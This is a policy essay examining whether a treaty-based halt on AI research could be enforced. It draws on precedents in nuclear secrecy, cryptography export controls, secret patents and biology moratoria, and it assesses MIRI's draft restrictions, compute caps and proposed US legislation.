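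The NSA had limited influence over cryptography researchers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting papers at a coming symposium might violate arms export law. The NSA's director later said the employee had acted on his own. The speakers went ahead, and nobody prosecuted them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes the case of George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who tried to patent an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him not to reveal how it worked and told him he could go to prison for two years if he did. It withdrew the order after a public outcry.

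Academics and the NSA then tried a voluntary system in which authors could send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to only two, and in both cases everyone agreed on a solution. Wallerstein doubted this would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Even so, the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through as more people entered the field.

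Scher lists a similar review of papers as one way to verify a ban on AI research. Such a review could work for the small amount of research that a treaty classified as controlled. It would be much harder to apply to AI research as a whole, which involves far more people.

In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption mainly through export rules. It treated putting encryption software on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials also applied such rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish a short encryption program and learned that he needed an arms export licence. By the late 1990s a researcher could print source code in a book without a licence but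 needed one to export the same code on a disk.

Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the lower court. The government appealed and lost again in 1999, but obtained a rehearing, which cancelled the second ruling. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing took place, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) argues that the government deliberately relaxed its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down.

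By then the controls had largely failed. Companies needed encryption for online payments and private messages, and researchers could discover the methods without access to government secrets. The most important method, public-key cryptography, lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British government mathematicians invented it in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics reinvented and published it within a few years.

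### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if a defence agency decides that revealing it would harm national security. Each order lasts at most a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) gives a total of 3,435 orders in mid-1951. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 5,784 at the end of September 2017, and *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a figure of 6,543 for 2025.

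The orders have lasted so long partly because most concern inventions the government paid for or has an interest in. Only 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 went to private inventors. An inventor working for the government or a military contractor may lose little from secrecy, because the main customer can still buy the product.

Independent inventors have fared worse. The law entitles them to compensation, but the committee found that they had made only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and that the government had rejected ten. It also found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Officials were sometimes slow to lift orders, too. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

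Congress intended many of these orders to last only for the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, but that emergency did not formally end for this purpose until 1979. This is a good example of Matthew Barnett's point that temporary restrictions can become permanent.

A similar law would do little to control AI algorithms, because it would apply only to people who seek a patent. AI researchers can publish a method without patenting it, and companies can keep their methods as trade secrets.

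### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

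Researchers had good reasons to cooperate. Respected colleagues had asked them to stop, the list of experiments was short, and they could expect to resume soon. There was also not yet a biotechnology industry that stood to lose money. The precedent supports a brief pause on narrowly defined work much better than it supports a halt of several decades.

The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities so they can learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Some complained that the pause was blocking useful work on vaccines and treatments, and the NIH exempted several projects. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began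 reviewing such proposals case by case.

Officials could enforce this pause by withholding money. They did not have to search laboratories or censor anybody, but they could not stop work that private donors or other governments paid for. In 2011, a government advisory board had tried to limit publication instead. It asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind a few months later, after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both were published.

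### How AI compares

The limits held best when few people could do the work. In 1939 only a handful of laboratories could measure the neutrons from fission, and in 1980 a committee like Breit's could have covered nearly all academic cryptography. Far more people can do frontier AI research, many useful experiments need little hardware, and AI systems may make human experts less necessary.

The nuclear record suggests that governments should control the scarce material first and use secrecy as a supplement. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, so this supports the chip-tracking half of MIRI's plan. However, better algorithms could make a chip shortage less of an obstacle than a uranium shortage has been.

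Officials could easily pause gain-of-function research because it was publicly funded, but private companies pay for most frontier AI research. Their investors expect much larger profits than the makers of encryption software did. Governments would have to use the law instead of grant conditions, and could expect far more opposition.

AI researchers also disagree about the danger. Most American physicists accepted censorship only when Germany was winning the war, and Fermi resisted even then. Szilard had predicted in 1935 that many people would think action premature until it was too late. His experience supports MIRI's fear of waiting for a consensus, but it shows how hard it is to persuade people before the danger is obvious. A serious AI disaster might produce agreement quickly, but the important methods might already be public by then.

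None of the six cases required rivals to trust each other. Szilard's plan was meant to keep results from Germany and the Soviet Union, and the American secrecy laws also aim to deny information to other countries. Both allowed one side to continue its work in secret. An AI halt would need the United States and China to stop the same work and prove to each other that they had stopped, so success at keeping secrets is only weak evidence that a research ban would hold.

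### What American free-speech law would allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific speech as well as political speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication instead of punishing it afterwards. A treaty would not change this, because the Supreme Court has held that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

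In the leading case on secrecy, in 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Other justices noted that Congress had not authorised the restraint. Congress could authorise such restraints in a law carrying out an AI treaty. Judge Warren gave great weight to the Atomic Energy Act when he ruled against *The Progressive*, though other courts do not have to follow his decision.

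A paper that explained how to build an ASI with a few hundred chips might meet Stewart's test if judges accepted that ASI would be catastrophic. An ordinary paper that made training 10 percent cheaper almost certainly would not, because its harm would be small and indirect and would depend on what many other people did later. MIRI worries that such improvements add up, but a court asked to block one paper would look mainly at that paper's effect.

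A licensing system would also face legal trouble. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found two main faults with the encryption rules. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and applicants had neither a firm deadline for a decision nor a right to go to court. The judges added that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas would appear to strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". The government later had the ruling cancelled, so it is no longer binding, but the judges based it on Supreme Court decisions that still are.

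Article VIII of MIRI's draft, which would bar publishing and teaching banned research, has similar weaknesses. It lets international officials define the categories of banned research, sets no deadline for them to answer researchers, and provides no appeal to a judge. Congress could add clear definitions, short deadlines and court review when writing the treaty into American law. These changes would improve its chances but make it harder to respond quickly to a new method.

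The government has more freedom to regulate code than papers, because code also makes a computer do something. In 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection, if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* quotes Peter Junger, the law professor who brought the case, calling it the leading decision on the subject. A model's weights are probably easier to restrict than source code, because they are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as an explanation of anything. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

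Limits on what researchers do would be even safer legally. Congress could very probably cap training runs, register chips and inspect data centres, because these rules restrict conduct rather than ideas. It could probably also ban specific experiments, as it already restricts work with dangerous germs. It could also attach conditions to public money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation gave a cryptographer a grant on condition that he let it check any results that might need to be classified, and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

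American law would therefore probably allow most of the limits on computing and some limits on experiments, but not a general ban on publishing or teaching AI research. China's government could impose such a ban much more easily. US negotiators might have to explain to China that American courts could strike down part of what they had promised.

### The secrets companies already keep

Leading AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data, training compute or training method, citing both competition and safety. This secrecy raises no constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restricts only the government, and employees agree to confidentiality when they take the job.

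The largest AI companies already publish little of their frontier research, so a ban on publication would probably affect them little and do little to slow their work. It would mostly affect academics and companies that release open models. Wartime physicists stopped publishing about fission and still built a bomb within five years. To stop progress inside OpenAI or Anthropic, governments would have to restrict and inspect the research itself.

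Commercial secrets also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. Once OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, others knew what to look for. Employees also take ideas to new jobs, and California, where many leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

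A treaty could slow this spread by making it a crime to pass on certain methods. But inspectors could not recognise a forbidden new technique without knowing what companies were already using, so the companies would first have to reveal their existing methods to officials from both the United States and China, including some that their competitors have not yet discovered.

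## What would science lose, and where would the line be drawn?

A compute cap would hold back some science even if all research stayed legal. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained its 2024 protein model ESM3 with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the draft treaties allow for any model. Larger successors would need a special exemption. Scientists would also have to go without bigger general-purpose models.

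Under a cap alone, a university could expect the best legal model to improve as algorithms did, and to pay less each year for the same results. MIRI wants to restrict research to stop most of that improvement, because it weakens the halt. Limits on chip design would also keep energy use high. A ban on better chips in 2020 would have left data centres using about three times as much electricity as Google's 2024 chips need for the same work.

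The size of these extra costs depends on which research the treaty restricts.

### Seven test cases

The table below applies two drafts to seven kinds of project. One is *Article VIII* in the September version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, and the other is the November version by Scher and colleagues. Neither draft discusses most of these cases, so the answers are inferences from the wording. "Restricted" means officials could either monitor the work or forbid it.

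| Project | September draft | November draft | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attention method | Restricted | Depends on the gain | What counts as a "dramatic" saving |
| Better optimiser | Restricted | Depends on the gain | Whether work on narrow models counts |
| Model compression for phones | Probably restricted | Probably legal | Whether smaller models make monitoring harder |
| Protein-design model | Legal if it uses known methods | Legal | Whether large runs could use new methods |
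| Robotics | Depends on the method | Legal for specific tasks | Robots that can do many tasks |
| Brain simulation | Probably legal | Probably legal | When neuroscience becomes AI research |
| Energy-saving AI chip | Restricted | Probably restricted | Whether phone chips count |

A transformer uses an operation called attention to determine which words in a text are relevant to one another. FlashAttention, from 2022, made attention faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory. With it, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a common software library, but another model, BERT, beat its previous speed record by only 15 percent. The September draft would cover both gains because it restricts anything that makes AI development more efficient. The threefold gain might count as "dramatic" under the November draft, but the 15 percent gain probably would not.

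FlashAttention reduces the time chips spend waiting for data, not the number of operations they perform. It therefore would not raise the capability that developers could reach under a cap measured in FLOP, though it would help an illegal project finish sooner. The November draft restricts methods that save "computational resources", but it is unclear whether that means operations or time on a chip.

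An optimiser is the rule for changing each weight during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that one called Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard optimiser. The September treaty's definition of frontier methods explicitly includes optimisers. The November text restricts only improvements for general-purpose AI, but an optimiser developed for recognising photographs may work just as well on a language model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a twofold saving is worth seven or eight months of progress, and officials would have to decide whether that counts as dramatic.

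Developers shrink models for phones by storing each weight with fewer digits or by distillation. The September draft restricts improvements in the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use", as well as training methods for consumer hardware. The November draft would probably allow compression, since it does not make an existing model more capable. But that draft also restricts research that would undermine verification, and a smaller model can run on fewer chips. This hardly matters for a translation app, but if the model could do AI research, halving its memory needs might let a secret project run twice as many copies.

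The treaty could delay research even in protein design, which looks like the easiest case because the November draft explicitly permits drug discovery. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the treaty's whitelist, with no automatic exception for narrow models. Training the protein model ESM3 took about a hundred times that much compute. A biologist who invented a better way to train such a model could test it on a small scale, but would have to wait for official approval before using it on a large one. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for medical work, but the United States or China could veto them.

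The November draft permits "robotics for specific tasks", which clearly covers a welding arm. A household robot is harder to classify. It needs to follow unfamiliar instructions to be useful, so many developers now build robots on models that combine vision, language and movement. A better way to train those models might well advance the general abilities that the treaty is meant to freeze.

In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections among the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Simulating the brain to learn how flies see would be neuroscience, which neither draft clearly covers. Using the map to design a new learning method would probably count as research into an approach beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues list connectomics, the mapping of brain connections, among the fields governments might restrict later if the work seemed likely to lead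 to ASI. A laboratory might therefore spend years on permitted research and then find that its next project was forbidden.

Chip designers would have the least freedom. Both drafts restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, however small the improvement. Their definition of an AI chip includes hardware that could be repurposed for AI and neural processing units, which most new phones now contain. The November draft's general limit to research that advances ASI or undermines verification might exempt a hearing-aid chip. But a chip that halved a data centre's electricity use would almost certainly be restricted, because it would also make a secret data centre easier to hide.

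### Why efficiency research is hard to isolate

A method that halves the operations needed to train a model roughly halves the electricity bill and the cost of renting chips. It also halves the compute needed to train a dangerous model of the same type. An engineer trying to save money and one trying to build ASI might run the same experiment. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defined an algorithmic improvement partly as one that reduces the compute, data or time required, which would cover almost any gain in efficiency.

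Even savings in running a finished model can matter. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI used its Sol model to cut its own serving costs by 20 percent, so the same budget buys 25 percent more output. For most customers that means a cheaper service, but if the models are doing AI research, it also means more research. The September draft is confusing on this point because it restricts gains in the efficiency of AI use, but its definition of frontier methods leaves out any technique that does not change a model's weights.

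If officials instead judged research by its purpose, they might badly misclassify it, as the transformer shows. Its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better system for translating English into German and French. A regulator applying the November wording could reasonably have classified it as application-specific work, which the treaty would permit and encourage. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and counts this as a problem for any system that requires researchers to submit their plans in advance.

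Another possible test is to ban a method if it still works well when other researchers apply it to a different field. This would have caught the transformer, but only after someone had tried it in another field. It would also catch many of the methods that science most needs, because protein models such as ESM3 are transformers too.

A limit on the size of the gain might be easier to apply, because reviewers could measure the gain, but they would still need to choose the scale of the test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so a small experiment might have made the transformer look much less important than it was.

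### Safety research that also improves capability

MIRI wants a halt partly to give researchers time to work out how to make ASI safe, work that its summary of the agreement calls "urgently needed". The September treaty provides for voluntary national contributions to research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers. Both drafts let officials exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training. But neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research, and some of the most successful safety methods have also made models much more useful.

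The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a program trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The September draft would restrict a similar discovery today. Under the November draft, officials would have to decide whether making a small model more useful than one a hundred times its size was a step towards ASI.

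Interpretability research raises the same problem. If researchers understand why a network fails, they may be able to build a better one. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, an online essay about the MIRI book, quotes a 2023 statement in which Nate Soares supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep it closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. The essay argues that a ban on publication could slow safety research, and that a secret laboratory might then build ASI without knowing the latest safety findings.

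One commenter replied that most of the secrecy would apply to architectures, algorithms and hardware. Governments already support large communities of researchers who do classified work, such as the physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Safety specialists could work in a similar system.

That arrangement could keep the research going, but few people could check it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the halt only after experts agree that alignment methods would work on ASI. Experts would struggle to agree if most of them could not read the work. An American classified laboratory would also normally exclude Chinese scientists, whose government would need to trust the results. A shared laboratory could solve that problem, though the two countries would first have to agree on who could work there.

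### Who would be affected

According to MIRI, 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Most academic groups could therefore keep their chips without monitoring. These groups would still be subject to the limits on research, because Article VIII has no minimum amount of compute. A mathematician who improved an optimiser with pencil and paper could be doing restricted research.

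Stanford University's AI Index counted more than 242,000 publications on AI in 2023. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received over 21,000 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted about 5,300. Many AI papers apply known methods to a particular problem, and a narrow ban would not cover them. But even if officials had to examine only a tenth of the 242,000, they would review about 24,000 papers a year, or nearly 100 every working day. The NSA's voluntary scheme for reviewing cryptography papers handled only a few dozen in its first years.

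Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed up such a review. They could probably clear a study that uses an old method to count whales, but they would be less reliable on an optimiser or a new kind of robot, where people would disagree about the right answer. Scher also points out that computer scientists sometimes develop their work in public code repositories, and that those in high-risk fields would have to stop doing so. Strangers could then no longer find mistakes in that work before publication.

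Restricting research would also cause trouble for doctoral students. About 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, according to Scher and colleagues, and teaching such established material would probably remain legal. But a doctoral student has to discover something new, and if officials banned a category of research, nobody could legally supervise a thesis in it. Universities might then stop training people in the subject well before anyone broke the law.

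### What narrow tools might not replace

MIRI's main answer to the loss of scientific benefits is that people could keep existing models and build specialised ones. This is a good answer for tasks with a clear target and plenty of data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, does little besides predict the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, yet two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It is less clear that narrow tools could replace general-purpose models in research that draws on several kinds of knowledge.

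In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, working in ordinary English. The comparison is imperfect, because the problems were different and all kinds of AI had improved. But it suggests that a general model can match or beat narrow ones even at a specialised task.

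Generality may matter even more in mathematical research. Specialised programs can check proofs and search for examples, but a major proof may depend on noticing that an idea from one branch of mathematics is useful in another. It is hard to see how developers could give a model that ability while keeping it narrow.

The general-purpose models that did so well in 2025 almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no developer could legally repeat that training under MIRI's treaty. Scientists could probably keep using existing models at first, but they might lose the best ones if governments decided that those models were too dangerous to leave in use because they could also help with AI research.

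Nobody can estimate what later models would discover. As an illustration, suppose that better general-purpose AI would prevent 1 percent of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A halt that delayed this benefit by 20 years would result in 12 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.15 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average, counting only people alive today. Somebody who thinks a halt would lower the risk by several percentage points could therefore accept even an enormous loss to medicine, while somebody who thinks the risk is negligible would have strong reason to reject the halt. A cap on training would cause some of this loss even without restrictions on research.

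### The case for open research

*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, summarises an essay by Daniel Castro, who works there. He argues that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on speculation, whereas AI is already helping to produce breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. He would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead of outlawing "the advancement of knowledge itself", and warns that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind.

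Scientists often cannot tell in advance which results will matter, so a regulator who forbids a line of research can also prevent discoveries that nobody expected. Published work lets people outside AI companies find errors and test the companies' claims, and it gives poorer universities access to methods they could not afford to develop. If the best methods were secret, the public would have to rely on the same firms and governments whose judgement it might want to question.

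Supporters of open models make a related argument. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes a July open letter in favour of open models, signed by Meta and Microsoft among others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in a post opposing a possible ban, and wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity and speed up innovation. Huang was defending open model weights, not open research, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run models. But much of his argument also applies to algorithms, because people working on safety and security can use published methods too.

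Vague rules could also discourage legal work. *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties in Sanders and Casar's bill would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A scientist unsure whether a project was legal might drop it, even if officials would have approved it. An earlier review in the same magazine, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, describes the MIRI book's plan as criminalising AI research.

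Some critics of a research ban take the danger seriously. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. But he objects to a permanent American ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he says is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He would rather let companies build more powerful systems once they have shown an independent authority that they can control those systems, because this would leave room for discovery and encourage safety research. MIRI's proposal avoids part of his criticism because it is international and meant to end, but his complaint about breadth still applies, particularly to the September draft.

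Some AI researchers support limits. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were supporting control over the speed of the work, a much weaker measure than making it a crime to publish an algorithm.

MIRI's *Why a research ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, calls the need for a ban "very bad news, and not what we wish were true". It argues that more breakthroughs could make superintelligence almost impossible to prevent, even with much harsher measures. Restricting one field now might therefore preserve more freedom later.

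This reply is persuasive if the danger is as great as MIRI believes and the ban stays narrow. Most doctors and engineers could then keep using AI without noticing Article VIII. The reply is less reassuring for computer scientists. The November draft protects more of their work than the September draft did, but mainly through vague words such as "significantly" and "dramatically".

MIRI guesses that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. People that anxious to avoid a serious crime would probably also avoid legal projects that looked similar. Quick, binding rulings from the treaty's research controls division on which projects are legal would help, but officials would often have to judge the effects of a discovery before anyone had made it.

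## Could a shorter or narrower halt do without these limits?

A halt that did not restrict research would spare computer scientists most of these burdens, and one that did not restrict chip production would spare chipmakers and their customers. Either would probably become ineffective sooner, but several people have proposed such halts. Whether one would last long enough depends on what governments want to do with the time.

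### A cap that falls every year

The simplest substitute for a research ban is to lower the compute cap as fast as algorithms improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil, takes this approach. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Member states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year. They would have to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but the treaty would not limit chip production or algorithm research.

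If the cap keeps falling, ordinary computers will eventually be able to break it. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single H100 would need 11,691 days, or 32 years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the cap fell 32-fold, one chip could break it within a year. A home computer with a tenth to a third of an H100's power could do so once the cap had fallen roughly 100- to 320-fold. The table shows how soon that would happen if the cap fell as fast as algorithms improved.

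| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until one H100 could break the cap within a year | Years until a home computer could |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 11.5 | 15 to 19 |
| 1.9× | 5.4 | 7 to 9 |
| 3× | 3.2 | 4 to 5 |
| 10× | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 |

The two lowest rates assume that progress slows because compute has stopped growing. At the usual historical estimate of 3×, governments could rely on a falling cap for about three years before single chips began to matter, and would have to think about home computers soon afterwards.

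If the cap fell threefold each year, after one year it would be close to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Better algorithms would make up for the lost compute only in fields whose methods improved as fast as those of language models. In slower fields, researchers could do less than before, and it might become illegal for a biologist to retrain last year's protein model.

The 2023 treaty would also forbid people to possess or use systems above the threshold. Each time governments lowered the threshold, they would outlaw models that people already had. The MIRI drafts leave existing models in use. Outlawing them has some logic, since a better fine-tuning method could make an old model dangerous, but officials would have to search for files as well as data centres.

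Members would separately prohibit human-level AI and ASI, however little compute a developer used. Better algorithms would not narrow this ban's legal scope, but inspectors could not judge a system's abilities until it existed.

Regulators would also have to know how fast to lower the cap. Article XIII of MIRI's November draft suggests testing models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute can now produce. Scher and colleagues want these tests even with research banned, because they expect some progress will be impossible to stop. MIRI's plan might therefore also need to lower its cap over time, though more slowly.

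### Limits on running models

A training cap does not limit how people use a finished model. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on running models as well as training them. He would have companies build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Chips could help enforce the rules by reporting their location, connecting only to approved chips, metering inference, keeping below a speed limit and proving what training they had done. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses the proposal in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026).

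Limits on inference would strengthen a compute cap, because a company that wanted AI systems to do its research would need to run many copies at once. But these limits would also weaken as algorithms improved, because a more efficient model does more with each operation. The measures all restrict hardware, so people could still discover such improvements.

Carlsmith expects tool AI to involve harsher trade-offs than Aguirre hopes, and sees it as a temporary stopping place. People would still want the benefits of more general systems, and the restrictions would become harder to maintain over time.

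### Stopping new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The ban would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI products before release and prevented new data centres from raising people's electricity bills. The bill does not limit training runs, algorithm research or chip manufacture.

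The bill might still reduce chip production. Most new AI chips go to the United States, and American companies would have far fewer places to put them. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Factories would probably make fewer AI chips if they could not sell them.

The bill does not define "upgrading". If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, American computing power would stop growing and then shrink as chips wore out. If it doesn't, companies could fill their existing buildings with much more powerful chips, and the ban would mainly limit their electricity supply.

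When Sanders announced the plan, people who worry about AI risk argued online about whether it would end the race to build human-level AI or only slow it. One supporter thought the race would be over if every country did the same. A critic replied that better algorithms would eventually let a single machine do what now takes a data centre, so ending the race would require destroying every chip able to run the finished AI. The supporter accepted this but thought the main question was how much algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. If about half of it does, a ban might cut overall progress to a quarter of its present speed. The AI Futures Model gives a similar slowdown for a freeze in 2027, but a much smaller one for a freeze in 2029.

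Another participant distinguished discovering how to build ASI from repeating the discovery. Someone who already knew how to build it might well manage with one data centre. Making the discovery with only one would be much harder, because researchers learn a great deal from building ever larger models.

A ban on new data centres would slow American companies considerably if Congress passed it soon enough, but the critic was right that it would not end the race. The companies would keep far more chips than any training run has used, and they could legally train larger models from the first day of the ban. One participant compared the slowdown to remission from cancer, which is worth having even if the disease may return.

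Some supporters valued a ban more for its message than for its effect on hardware. They thought it would show other governments and young researchers that the United States considered advanced AI dangerous. They also thought Congress would be more willing to pass another limit once it had passed one. Others feared that the United States would slow down just as China began to try harder. One reply was that the United States could wait for a while because it had about five times as much AI compute as China in mid-2025.

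### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would restrict AI systems directly. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.

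The threshold is ten times MIRI's cap, so algorithms would need to improve less before developers could match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP while staying below the limit. This would take about two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or one year if they became ten times as efficient. Either period might be long enough for a pause that lasts only until a department opens, but would be too short if Congress argued for years about the department's budget or rules.

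The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. It covers AI that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems with a "precursor" trait, which, according to Reason, the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Better algorithms could not make such a system legal under this ban or the similar one in the 2023 treaty, but they could make it easier to build in secret.

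This ban might restrict some algorithm research indirectly. One precursor trait is the ability to automate AI research, so a laboratory could not develop a system with that ability, even as an experiment. The ban would probably still allow researchers to test a new optimiser on small models. An early summary by Sanders and Casar mentions neither a general limit on algorithm research nor a cap on chip production, but it does propose export controls to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

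The most obvious weakness of a national halt is that other countries could keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to restrain other countries, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. These guesses cover only the time needed to reach the American frontier, and getting from there to ASI could take much longer. Export controls might add some time.

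The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause before such an agreement exists. Roll Call reports that he replied that no other industry is regulated through voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not explain why their foreign competitors would stop.

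### Why a few years might be enough

A pause of six months or a year would hardly need research limits. Algorithms would improve little in that time, and governments would need much of it to agree on which research to forbid. A new quota on chip production would also make little difference, because nearly all the chips a defector could use would already exist.

A short pause would also be easier to police. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about 6,400 H100s would need six months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They expect inspectors to begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of an agreement, and those above 1,000 by the tenth day. Finding every cluster above 16 H100s would take two years, but a six-month pause on the largest runs would not require that. Inspectors could police the pause with sales records, satellite images and visits, without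 interviewing researchers about their work.

Carlsmith makes a strong case that the first years of a halt are also the most valuable. Delay does harm if safe ASI would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe ASI would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

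Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of safety research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year would lower the risk by four percentage points, the fifth by 1.6 and the ninth by less than 0.7. Someone who compared these reductions only with the death rate of people alive today would end the halt after eight years. Someone who cared only about the survival of civilisation, and used the 0.1 percent figure, would continue for about 17. In both cases, the first four years would remove more than half of the original risk.

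Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only the interests of people alive now and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is generally not worth it. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. But both arguments support ending the halt once further delay would do more harm than good, rather than waiting for proof or near-unanimous agreement that ASI is safe.

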